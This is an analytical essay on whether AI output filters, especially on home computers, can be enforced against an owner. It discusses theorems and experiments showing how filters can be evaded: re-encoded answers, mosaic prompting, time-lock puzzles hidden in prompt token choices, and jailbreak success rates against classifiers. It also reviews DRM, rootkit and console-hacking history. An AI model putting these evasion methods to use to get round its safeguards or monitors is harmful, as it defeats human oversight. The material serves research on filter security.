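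A slow channel protects large outputs far better than small ones. At one bit per second, a 4-gigabyte film would take about a thousand years to leak. A 2,000-character recipe would take under four and a half hours, and a 128-bit key that unlocks the film about two minutes.

Lampson's customer wanted the program confined, whereas an owner who wants the forbidden output will be looking for what the covert channel carries, and can measure anything about the machine, including its power draw. Still, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that research on confinement gives engineers a reason to check whether a monitor observes every action and can stop it, but doesn't prove that every method of confinement must fail.

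### Filters that judge meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about re-encoding in language models. They distinguish syntactic rules from semantic ones. A syntactic rule concerns the characters in a text, such as a list of banned slurs, and a program can check it exactly. A semantic rule concerns what the text means, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect semantic filter for texts that describe programs, but Glukhov and colleagues also wanted a result for real systems, which limit the length of every text.

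They start from the premise that if a text is forbidden, an encoded version of it is forbidden too when it goes to a user who can decode it. They then make two assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes to its answer before printing it.
- The filter sees only the output, and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse.

Suppose the filter forbids "cat" and permits "sun". One reversible transformation swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. The model might have produced "sun" by applying this swap to "cat", and the user might be able to undo it. By the premise, the filter should then have forbidden "sun". The same argument works for any other permitted text, so the filter must either permit everything or forbid everything.

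The theorem depends heavily on what the user might know. Someone who asks a model to swap "cat" and "sun" already has both texts and learns nothing from the answer. A user who wants a text he doesn't have must choose a transformation that works on any text, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Many such transformations produce gibberish, which a filter can refuse, though it will then also refuse some harmless files that look like gibberish. A filter that also reads the user's request may detect the instruction to encode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that use both input and output, and they did not study filters that read the model's internal calculations.

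In principle, a perfect filter exists for any fixed set of forbidden texts of limited length, because the filter could contain the whole list. Amer and colleagues explain that this doesn't conflict with the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues, in which the forbidden set changes with what the recipient can decode.

The assumption about the model was generous in 2023, when language models often made mistakes in such transformations unless they had a tool for running code. Disguising answers still made later models less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and it got 74.2 per cent right. Its score fell to 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer. The gap between those two figures worried the researchers because it suggested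 that attackers could find disguises that reduced the model's accuracy less.

### A forbidden whole from permitted pieces

Besides disguising a forbidden text by re-encoding it, a user can assemble one from pieces that are all permitted, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting. Suppose a filter blocks the complete solution to a crossword but allows the answer to any single clue. A user can get the complete solution by asking about each clue in a separate conversation, even though the filter applies its rule correctly every time.

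In the most extreme case, the filter permits only the answers "yes" and "no". Computers commonly store each letter as 8 bits, so "cat" is a string of 24 ones and zeros. If the model follows instructions well enough, the user can ask whether the first bit is a one, then the second, and so on, and reconstruct the word after 24 conversations. Any filter that permits at least two different outputs has this weakness if it checks each output separately.

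The method is laborious for anything longer. A 2,000-character text would take 16,000 conversations, and the model would have to work from exactly the same text in every one, although language models normally vary their wording. The user also has to know how to put the pieces together. The crossword solver has a grid, but someone who can put single letters in the right order must already know the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

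"LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?" concludes that restricting a model's outputs is a computer security problem that better text recognition alone won't solve. It suggests standard security remedies, including access controls and user monitoring. A company that keeps records could notice 16,000 unusual conversations from one account, but nobody keeps such records for a model run on the user's own computer.

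### Time-lock puzzles

Glukhov and colleagues' scheme requires the model and the user to share a code that the filter lacks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by using a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced such puzzles in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future.

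A small example uses the prime numbers 23 and 47:

1. The setter multiplies the primes to get 1,081. She publishes 1,081, a starting number, 2, and the instruction to square it ten times. She keeps the primes secret.
2. The solver squares 2, squares the result, and so on, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,081. This gives 4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1,048, 8, 64 and finally 853, which is the solution.
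3. The setter takes a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Because she has the primes, she can calculate (23 − 1) × (47 − 1) = 1,012, and a theorem of Euler's lets her replace the power 1,024 with its remainder after division by 1,012, which is 12. She works out 2^12 = 4,096, divides by 1,081 and has the remainder, 853.

The shortcut saves little work when there are only ten squarings. With a million, the setter needs only a few dozen multiplications, while the solver has to do all million. More processors don't help the solver, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before. Nobody has proved there is no faster way, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades. 1,081 is easy to factor, so real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

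The setter can now use the solution as the key to encrypt a message. Anyone who does the squarings can read it, without having agreed on a secret with her.

### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

Ball and colleagues' first theorem concerns filters that read the user's prompt before it reaches the model. To hide a puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt, they use the random choices a language model makes when it writes. Suppose a model writing a harmless question has reached "How often should I water my", with "roses" and "tulips" equally likely to come next. The program would normally pick one at random, but it can instead use the next bit of a hidden message, writing "roses" for 0 and "tulips" for 1. If the bits of the message look random, the question looks like any other. Someone with the same model can recalculate the probabilities and read the bits back.

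The attack in the proof has four steps:

1. The attacker sets a time-lock puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with its solution.
2. She converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
3. She uses these bits for the random choices in writing a harmless prompt.
4. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. If the decryption works, it answers the hidden request. If not, it answers the visible prompt as usual.

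By Theorem 1, if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from ordinary ones, so it has to let both through or refuse both. Here "much faster" means taking fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is the number of squarings needed to solve the puzzle and ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and t were a million, for example, the limit would be about a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that can run long enough to solve the puzzle.

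Ordinary models don't look for hidden puzzles in questions about tulips, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may seem contrived. But they argue that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a law that relies on a single low-compute filter for all models. It matters for home computers because an owner can build the model in the proof by attaching a decoding program to an ordinary model. However, the argument depends on where the filter sits, because a filter between the decoding program and the ordinary model receives the request in plain text.

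### Answers that no efficient filter can recognise

Filters that read the model's answer have more information, but Theorem 4 in the 2025 version shows that this isn't always enough. For any language model, there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful, and no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The filter can have more time because the second model now sets the puzzle, hiding it in the random choices of a harmless-looking answer, and never has to solve it. The puzzle can therefore require an enormous number of squarings. The proof uses 2^λ, where λ is roughly the key length in bits, so λ = 100 would mean about 10^30 squarings. The filter still needs a time limit, since with unlimited time it could break the encryption. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography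 to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem as a security game, keeps the limit for this reason.

In the proof, a "harmfulness oracle", a hypothetical judge with as much time as it needs, opens the puzzle and rates the answer by its contents. In practice, an answer that no one opens would do no harm. The more realistic case has a smaller puzzle, which the proof also allows, though it gives weaker protection against filters. Suppose a computer can do a million squarings per second and the puzzle takes 86.4 billion. The user can solve it in a day, but a filter that has to decide within a second can do only 1/86,400 of the work. The theorem still requires a model that somebody has built or trained to hide things in its answers.

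*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes narrower claims than the 2025 version. The 2025 abstract ended by arguing that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The new title and abstract omit this argument, which remains as an interpretation in an appendix. The abstract now says that the results on prompts hold when the filter has less computing power than the model. The earlier text called filtering harmful inputs without access to the model's internals "in principle, impossible", but the published discussion says it can't be done with far fewer resources than the model uses. Theorem 4 has become Theorem 2 and now compares the harmful answers with the first model's answers to a particular prompt.

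Some of the broad language remains in the published conclusion that resources invested in safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". The theorems don't support this as a general rule. They show that, for some models, every filter that uses much less computation than the model fails, but they don't establish a minimum amount of computation for filtering the models people actually use.

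### From worst cases to ordinary use

Amer and colleagues explain why we can't infer much about average performance from results of this kind. If no program can decide every case of a rule, every filter for a model that can produce any text will misclassify infinitely many texts, but those texts might almost never come up.

Whatever people use a model for, some finite list of texts covers all but, say, one in a million of its outputs. A filter that passed only the permitted texts on that list would never let a forbidden text through, and would wrongly block at most one output in a million. Nobody could build this filter, because the list would be absurdly long and there is no general method of compiling it. But the filter exists mathematically, so undecidability does not imply any minimum error rate in ordinary use.

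A filter that rarely makes errors on ordinary requests can still fail against someone who searches for its errors. Suppose a fraction α of all uses come from attackers, who get a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each success does at least L in damage. The average loss per use is at least α × σ × L. If one use in 100,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the loss is $5 per use, regardless of the filter's error rate on ordinary requests. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing both its error rate on ordinary traffic and how often it stops people who are trying to beat it.

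### Measured performance on hosted models

Anthropic has published figures for the filters on its own servers, which it calls constitutional classifiers. These are models trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, mainly concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early system raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

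That generation of filters judged the prompt and the answer separately. In further tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers got through by scattering a request across a longer text or by having the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. These are practical versions of composition and re-encoding. The researchers replaced the prompt filter with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it.

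The exchange classifier required a lot of computation, so a linear probe, which requires much less, was added in front of it. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its answer. For a mid-sized open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a second classifier, and the system uses the two scores together to determine whether to refuse.

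Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system with eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Running cost (older filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
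| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system refused one request in 2,000 on real traffic in December 2025. The new filters add about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model, assuming the older ones added roughly a quarter, as they did in 2025. The evidence on security is weaker than it looks, because one successful attack in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older filters' rate of 0.019. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no attacker got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail, but experts outside the paid programme found attacks of that breadth on the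 third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The researchers also ran a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. Only about 1.4 per cent succeeded, but the attackers had not been trying to beat this probe.

This is consistent with the theorems of Ball and colleagues, which concern filters outside the model. A probe reads the model's internal calculations, so it can use work the model has already done. If the model decoded a hidden request, those calculations would contain some trace of it, though a probe trained on ordinary examples might miss the trace.

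An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most, so a filter can refuse very little overall and still shut out most of one profession. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Retraining the classifier with more detailed rules cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. The company said that professional biologists still couldn't use the model for research or drug development, because virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

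Many of these refusals are intentional. Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests to catch more of the similar harmful ones, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch and no evidence of an attack in its most serious category. Even so, at the end of November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models until safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

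### Why a company's server is the favourable case

A company that chooses which model runs on its server can train a probe for that model and give a classifier the whole conversation. A filter built into a home computer would have to work with any model the owner downloads, and each new model would need its own probe. If the filter checked only the screen or saved files, it would not have the question that prompted the text.

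Filters are also harder to run on a home computer. Llama Guard 4, a downloadable filter model from Meta, has about 12 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 6 gigabytes, more than the 4-gigabyte language model that fits on an ordinary laptop. Some smaller filters fit on a personal computer, but two of them, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, did badly in experiments that Ball and colleagues ran to accompany their theorems. The researchers used each filter to check 1,097 known attack prompts and then the answers. Between 20 and 23 per cent of the attempts got past Llama Guard 2 at both stages, and between 66 and 71 per cent got past ShieldGemma. Putting the prompts into simple ciphers raised the share that passed Llama Guard 2's first check from 34 per cent to between 66 and 88 per cent. The attacks differ from those in Anthropic's tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and these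 filters are too weak for the results to tell us much about the theorems.

A server filter covers only the traffic that passes through it, so it cannot check the outputs of a model running locally. A company can also leave gaps in its own filtering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had its bioweapon classifiers switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic could inspect and correct this gap because it was in the company's own arrangements.

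A company that hosts a model can also see attacks on it, so it can limit the number of attempts, study them and close the attackers' accounts. On a home computer, an owner making one attempt per second could match the 198,000 attempts made on Anthropic's final system in 55 hours without anybody noticing. If he finds a method that works, he can keep using it on that model and that version of the filter, whereas a company can retrain its filter and replace it for every user at once.

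## Stopping the owner from removing the filter

If the owner of a home computer can delete a filter, he doesn't need to evade it. A filter meant to restrict the owner therefore needs protection, but that protection is also software or hardware in the owner's possession.

### The Anderson conditions

Computer scientists worked out what a trustworthy checker needs in 1972, in a study for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one large computer, and feared that a user might write a program that took over the machine and read everyone's secrets. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

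1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
2. Every attempt passes through the monitor.
3. The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how systems on sale at the time failed. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system was doing something on the program's behalf, such as reading a file, which broke the second condition. Anderson argued that any program that can run without being checked counts as part of the monitor and has to meet the other two conditions itself. The operating system did not, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

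This rule is hard to meet with a filter for home computers. If the operating system can switch the filter off, the operating system is part of the monitor, and the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code.

By default, a filter doesn't resist tampering by the computer's owner. In Anderson's study, a malicious user could run any program from a terminal, but the computer was in a guarded room, and the study's stated principles assume adequate physical security. The owner of a home computer can remove the disk, connect it to another computer and delete the filter while it isn't running. Encrypting the disk prevents this only if the computer can unlock the disk and the owner can't, so the computer has to keep a key secret from its owner.

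### A player that hides its own key

Film and music companies have been trying to do this for decades. The best-known early attempt was the Content Scramble System, which protected films on DVDs from 1996. It worked in four steps:

1. The studio encrypted the film with a title key.
2. It encrypted the title key with a disc key and put the result on the disc.
3. It also put about 400 encrypted copies of the disc key on the disc, each locked with a different player key.
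4. Each manufacturer built a player key into its players. The player used it to recover the disc key, then the title key, then the film.

Someone who owned both a disc and a player therefore had everything needed to decrypt the film, though the player key was hidden. Finding the key in a standalone player might mean opening a chip, but in a software player the key was in the memory of the owner's PC. In 1999, a small group of programmers found the key in a player made by the company Xing, which had hidden it badly. One of them, a Norwegian teenager called Jon Lech Johansen, published DeCSS, a program that saved films without their encryption.

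The designers had planned for a leaked player key by letting studios leave the matching copy of the disc key off future discs, but this would not have protected discs already sold. The keys were also only 40 bits long, and within weeks of the leak a programmer published shortcuts that let an ordinary PC find a disc key in under a minute without a player key.

A stronger cipher would have stopped the shortcuts but not the theft from Xing's player. Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, but here the intended recipient is the adversary, and the player must decrypt the film to show it to him. As Doctorow described, the seller has to stop the owner from saving the decrypted film and from finding the key, and then has to stop anyone who succeeds from sharing the film, explaining the method or publishing the key. Only the first two are problems of computer design. The other three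 concern what people share with each other, and governments tried to deal with them by law, beginning with an international copyright treaty in 1996.

### One expert is enough

In 2002, Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft made the same argument about copies that Schneier had made about tools for breaking protection. Their paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, uses "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. It assumes that some users of any widely distributed work will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them. If so, every popular work leaks, and the leaked copy reaches everyone who wants it.

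Suppose a million people own a protected film, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the protection. If their efforts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Making the protection ten times harder to break raises that chance only to about 37 per cent. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) called this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model.

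Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if a method that breaks one player also works on every other player, and strong if it works on no others. Their example of a weak system was the DVD system. DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law made it a crime to develop such tools.

They also considered a proposal close to a filter on every computer, in which PCs would look for hidden marks in music and films and refuse to play unlicensed copies. They thought putting the detector in software, including the operating system, would be largely meaningless because owners could replace it and share the replacement. A detector in a sound or graphics card would be harder to replace, but once someone learned to remove the marks, it would be useless within days, even though consumers expect hardware to last for years.

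The argument depends on how fast copies travel. Biddle and colleagues accepted that even weak protection is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups, and that delays and limited bandwidth matter when sharing is somewhat wider. They also excluded military and industrial secrets, which only a few people hold. For a computer that blocks forbidden outputs, people might share the output itself, such as a film, or a program that removes the filter. If each owner wants a different output, sharing one person's results won't help the others much, but sharing the program will.

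### The Sony rootkit

An ordinary music CD has no key to hide, because every CD player must be able to read it. The record company Sony BMG tried instead to control the buyer's PC. Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* reports that the company put a system called XCP on more than 4.7 million discs, covering 52 titles. When a buyer inserted the disc, Windows automatically started an installer. Once the buyer accepted the licence, XCP blocked every program except its own player from reading the music. The player allowed a limited number of copies of the album, typically three.

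Owners could get round nearly every part of this. Holding the Shift key while inserting the disc stopped the installer from starting. Tape over the outer edge of the disc covered the software but left the music readable. During installation, XCP looked for nearly 200 known copying programs by name, so an owner could rename one to avoid detection. The player kept its count of remaining copies in a file on the PC, so an owner could back up that file, burn a copy of the disc and restore the file. Encrypting the file didn't prevent this, because the owner didn't need to read it.

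The owner could also uninstall XCP, so its makers had the disc install a rootkit, which is software that conceals programs from the person running the computer. The rootkit altered four of the functions Windows uses to list files, settings and running programs, so that the lists left out anything whose name began with a particular prefix. Writers of malicious software could hide their own programs by using the same prefix, and at least two did.

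The rootkit failed too. Mark Russinovich found XCP on one of his own computers while testing a rootkit detector he had co-written, and published his discovery on 31 October 2005. Sony BMG later recalled the discs. XCP worked by altering the core of Windows, which the owner could also alter. Halderman and Felten concluded that a vendor can do little to stop someone with administrator rights from deactivating this kind of software.

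### Where copy protection has worked

Copy protection has done better where delay is valuable. Denuvo, a commercial system, ties a PC game to one machine and scrambles the checking code. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that games would be easier to protect than films, because a film player must keep a secret as well as resist alteration. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers needed about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. An improved version lasted about a year and a half, but by 2017 crackers were again releasing cracked copies on the day games went on sale. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people were working on cracking Denuvo, and most protected games stayed uncracked.

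William Volckmann, a researcher at the Institute for Private Capital, used data on 86 games released between 2014 and 2022 to estimate the value of delaying a crack. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its first week earned about 20 per cent less than it would have with Denuvo intact. The loss fell to 5 per cent for a crack after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve. For a game that would have earned $100 million uncracked, six weeks of protection was therefore worth about $15 million compared with a crack in the first week. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives an average fall of 15 per cent in revenue over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20 per cent. These estimates compare different games, so the cracked ones may have differed in other ways, but heise notes that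 expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked faster.

In December 2025, a group called MKDev published a way to bypass Denuvo with a hypervisor, a program that runs below an operating system and controls what the operating system can observe about the hardware. The owner turned off most of Windows' low-level security, installed the crackers' hypervisor and ran Windows on top of it. When Denuvo checked the machine, the hypervisor intercepted the check and supplied the expected result. Denuvo runs as an ordinary program, so it could not reliably detect this. Tom's Hardware reports that a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* was out within an hour and one for *Crimson Desert* on launch day.

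Denuvo then turned to the courts, suing a cracker known as voices38 over 26 games in September 2026 (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). Later that month, the group behind the hypervisor bypasses reportedly shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern (TweakTown, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, 2026). At the end of November, Denuvo still had not found out who voices38 was (Sobiraj, *Denuvo versus voices38*, 2026). The lawsuit may have deterred some experts, but it didn't restore Denuvo's control over anyone's PC.

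Streaming companies instead send lower-quality video to devices they trust less. Google's Widevine system has one version that runs in a phone's protected hardware and another that runs as ordinary software. Netflix limits phones with only the software version to 480-line video, which has about a fifth as many pixels as 1,080-line video. In 2019, the security researcher David Buchanan said he had broken the software version in a few evenings, but this exposed only the lower-quality video. High-resolution copies of streamed films still appear on file-sharing sites, so some people can get past the hardware version too. This method limits what each break exposes, but it works only if the company has something to withhold.

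### Building a locked computer layer by layer

Suppose a manufacturer wants a filter to inspect all text before a home computer displays, prints or sends it, whatever the owner does. The manufacturer could lock the computer one layer at a time, but it would have to lock every layer, because the owner could use any unlocked one to bypass the filter.

The lowest layer is the boot code, the first instructions the processor runs when the power comes on. The manufacturer can build them permanently into the chip, together with a public key. Anyone with the public key can check a digital signature, but only the manufacturer, which holds the matching private key, can make one. If the owner could replace the boot code, he could install a version that accepts any signature, which would make every later check worthless.

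Secure boot extends the check upwards, with each piece of software checking the signature of the next before running it. If the boot code were fixed but the program that loads the operating system checked nothing, the owner could load an operating system with no filter. Most PCs are designed to let their owners turn secure boot off or add their own keys, so it protects owners from intruders without restricting them. A manufacturer that wants to restrict the owner must also block old versions of its software, because a release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Microsoft's Xbox 360 did this by burning fuses inside the processor during some updates, after which the console would not start older software.

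The filter would probably be part of the operating system, which controls what reaches the screen, the disk and the network. An owner who could change the operating system could delete the filter. Even an owner who could only add a driver (a small program that lets the operating system use a device) could alter the functions the filter relies on, the way Sony's rootkit altered functions in Windows. A lock on the operating system would also have to exclude anything that might run beneath it, such as the hypervisor that defeated Denuvo.

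Suppose the manufacturer locks all this but lets the owner install any application. The owner can't remove the filter, but he can install a program that re-encodes the forbidden text before the filter inspects it. The manufacturer therefore has to permit only programs on an allowlist, and that list has to exclude interpreters and anything else that runs other programs.

Existing locked platforms don't go that far. Apple approves the applications in the iPhone's App Store, and since 2024 it has accepted emulators that run games for old consoles. The iPhone's web browser runs programs from any website, within limits of memory and speed. Apple's lock controls what programs can do to the phone and to each other, but the owner can still compute almost anything. A phone would have to be much more restrictive than an iPhone to enforce a rule about outputs.

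The computer's memory also needs protection, because a signature shows only that a program was unaltered when it loaded. If the owner can write to memory afterwards, for example through a debugging port, they can change the filter's result from "block" to "allow". An owner who can only read memory can still copy a key or a decrypted film. Manufacturers therefore disable debugging ports, encrypt the memory or keep the keys in a separate small processor.

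The last layer, remote attestation, gives a distant company evidence of which software the computer is running. A typical exchange works like this:

1. As the computer starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. A protected register combines the fingerprints by the rule: new value = H(old value, fingerprint). H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to steer towards a chosen result.
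2. The company's server sends a random number, so that the computer can't reuse an old reply.
3. The chip signs the random number and the register's value with a private key installed at the factory.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the value with that of approved software. If both are right, it sends what the owner asked for, such as the key to a film.

Without attestation, a fully locked computer would still enforce its own restrictions, but the server couldn't distinguish it from an open PC running a program that imitates it, and would send the film key to either. With attestation, the imitation fails because the PC doesn't have the private key needed to produce the signature.

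Under Anderson's rule, anything that can bypass the monitor counts as part of the monitor. If the filter covers every output, the monitor includes the boot code, the operating system, the memory and any application that can disguise text or run other programs. To stop the owner from removing the filter, someone else must control all of these, which makes the computer a locked platform even if the filter forbids only one string. A manufacturer with a more modest aim can leave some layers open. A filter that is on by default will stop many casual owners, and Denuvo's anti-tamper software earned publishers money for years on PCs that their owners controlled.

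### How long phones and consoles held

Phones and games consoles come closest to a full lock on products sold to the public. Their records vary widely.

| Device | On sale from | First public break, or an important later one | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Early 2002 | A secret key crossed an unencrypted connection between two chips | New boot code in later consoles, which hackers also broke within months |
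| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | August 2011 | An electrical pulse upset a check during start-up | Changes to later hardware |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | A flaw in the handling of USB devices | Update within weeks |
| iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | Faults in the software | Updates, followed by new breaks |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | A fault in the chip's permanent boot code | Corrected chips in new consoles only |

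One open component was enough to let copied games run on the Xbox 360. The main processor checked signatures, but hackers could replace the disc drive's software. In 2006 they made the drive report copied discs as originals. The copied games still had valid signatures, so the console ran them.

Sony's worst failure on the PlayStation 3 was mathematical. To sign a piece of software with fingerprint h, Sony needed its private key d and a new random number k. The signature consisted of a number r, calculated from k, and a number s:

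s = (h + r × d) / k

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime number. Sony used the same k every time, so r was always the same too. With two signatures, anyone could subtract one equation from the other, which removes d, and rearrange the result to find k:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Putting k back into the first equation gives the private key:

d = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r

A group of hackers presented a way to recover the keys Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software in December 2010, and signing keys were public within days. Owners could then sign their own programs, and the console accepted them as Sony's. Sony changed the keys for later software, but a console that its owner never updated still accepted programs signed with the old ones.

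How quickly a maker can repair a break depends mainly on which layer of the system has the fault. In May 2020, a group released a tool that unlocked iPhones with the newest software, and Apple fixed the fault within about ten days. Nintendo had sold more than 17 million Switch consoles when hackers published a fault in the permanent boot code, and it couldn't repair any of them. A similar fault disclosed in 2019 affected iPhones from the 4S to the X, about six years of models, but an attacker needed a cable to use it and had to repeat the attack after every restart.

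Some locks last. No public method for playing copied games on Microsoft's Xbox One appeared in the ten years after it went on sale in 2013. From 2016, Microsoft also let owners switch the console into a developer mode and run their own programs there, separately from commercial games, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the lock. PlayStation 3 owners could similarly run their own programs at first, by installing Linux. The serious breaks of that console's lock came in 2010, the year Sony withdrew the Linux option, although some attacks had begun earlier and the timing doesn't prove that the withdrawal caused the breaks.

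Console makers can refuse to let an altered console play online and can make new games require the latest update, so owners have a reason to accept security fixes. Someone trying to ban an output would lack this advantage, because an owner who wants the output and already has a machine that produces it can disconnect the machine and never update it. An owner with an ordinary PC also doesn't need to break a console to run his own programs.

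### Physical attacks on protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It offers a way to meet Anderson's condition about tampering without locking every layer above it. The protected area that holds one program and its data is often called an enclave. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell versions mainly for data centres, where customers run programs on somebody else's computers. Newer versions are designed to protect whole virtual computers or graphics processors, according to Georgia Tech's summary of *TEE.fail*.

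In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks that require physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attackers placed a small circuit board between the memory modules and their slots. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. If a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", an observer who learns which encrypted value means "yes" can recognise it there from then on without the encryption key. TEE.fail recorded memory traffic and used patterns like this, while Battering RAM made two addresses lead to the same physical place in memory.

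The attacks also threaten attestation. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail let attackers extract a key that Intel's system uses to certify its attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that an ordinary program is running inside protected hardware, and a server that relies on the statement will send that program the secret.

The manufacturers did not dispute that the attacks worked. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because its product does not promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM's discoverers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness. *TEE Anchor* says that a fix requires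 changing the processor's encryption hardware.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for data centres. A cloud customer worries about other customers and dishonest administrators, and guards keep most people away from the machines. In guidance after the attacks, Intel pointed out that an operator can use the chips' certificates to show which machines it physically controls, so a customer can trust a machine partly because of where it is kept. On a home computer, the filter has to stop the owner, who has physical access to the machine. The manufacturers' guarantee does not cover attacks by the owner, for the same reason that Anderson's principles assumed a guarded room.

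*TEE Anchor* notes that an earlier version of Intel's technology for consumer PCs resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write, even for the same data at the same address. This protection limited how much memory the consumer version could reserve, typically to 128 megabytes, and Intel dropped the varying encryption when it expanded the technology for large servers. Intel also left the technology out of its mainstream consumer processors starting in 2021.

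*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack used one flaw to run the researchers' own code on the chip's security processor, then a second to read the secret from its fuses. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from this secret and the version of the installed software, so an attacker who has the secret can make an outdated machine appear up to date.

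Owners can also exploit old faults by using machines that haven't been repaired. When a researcher announced in 2024 that he had extracted root keys from Intel's technology, Intel (2024) replied that the testers had physical access to systems without the latest repairs and had used weaknesses it had already fixed. This may reassure a cloud customer, who can insist on updated machines, but a home owner who wants the key will look for a machine without the repairs. The company can try to revoke that machine's keys or refuse attestations from old versions, but it can't take back a film or file that the owner has already decrypted.

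### An enclave beside an open system

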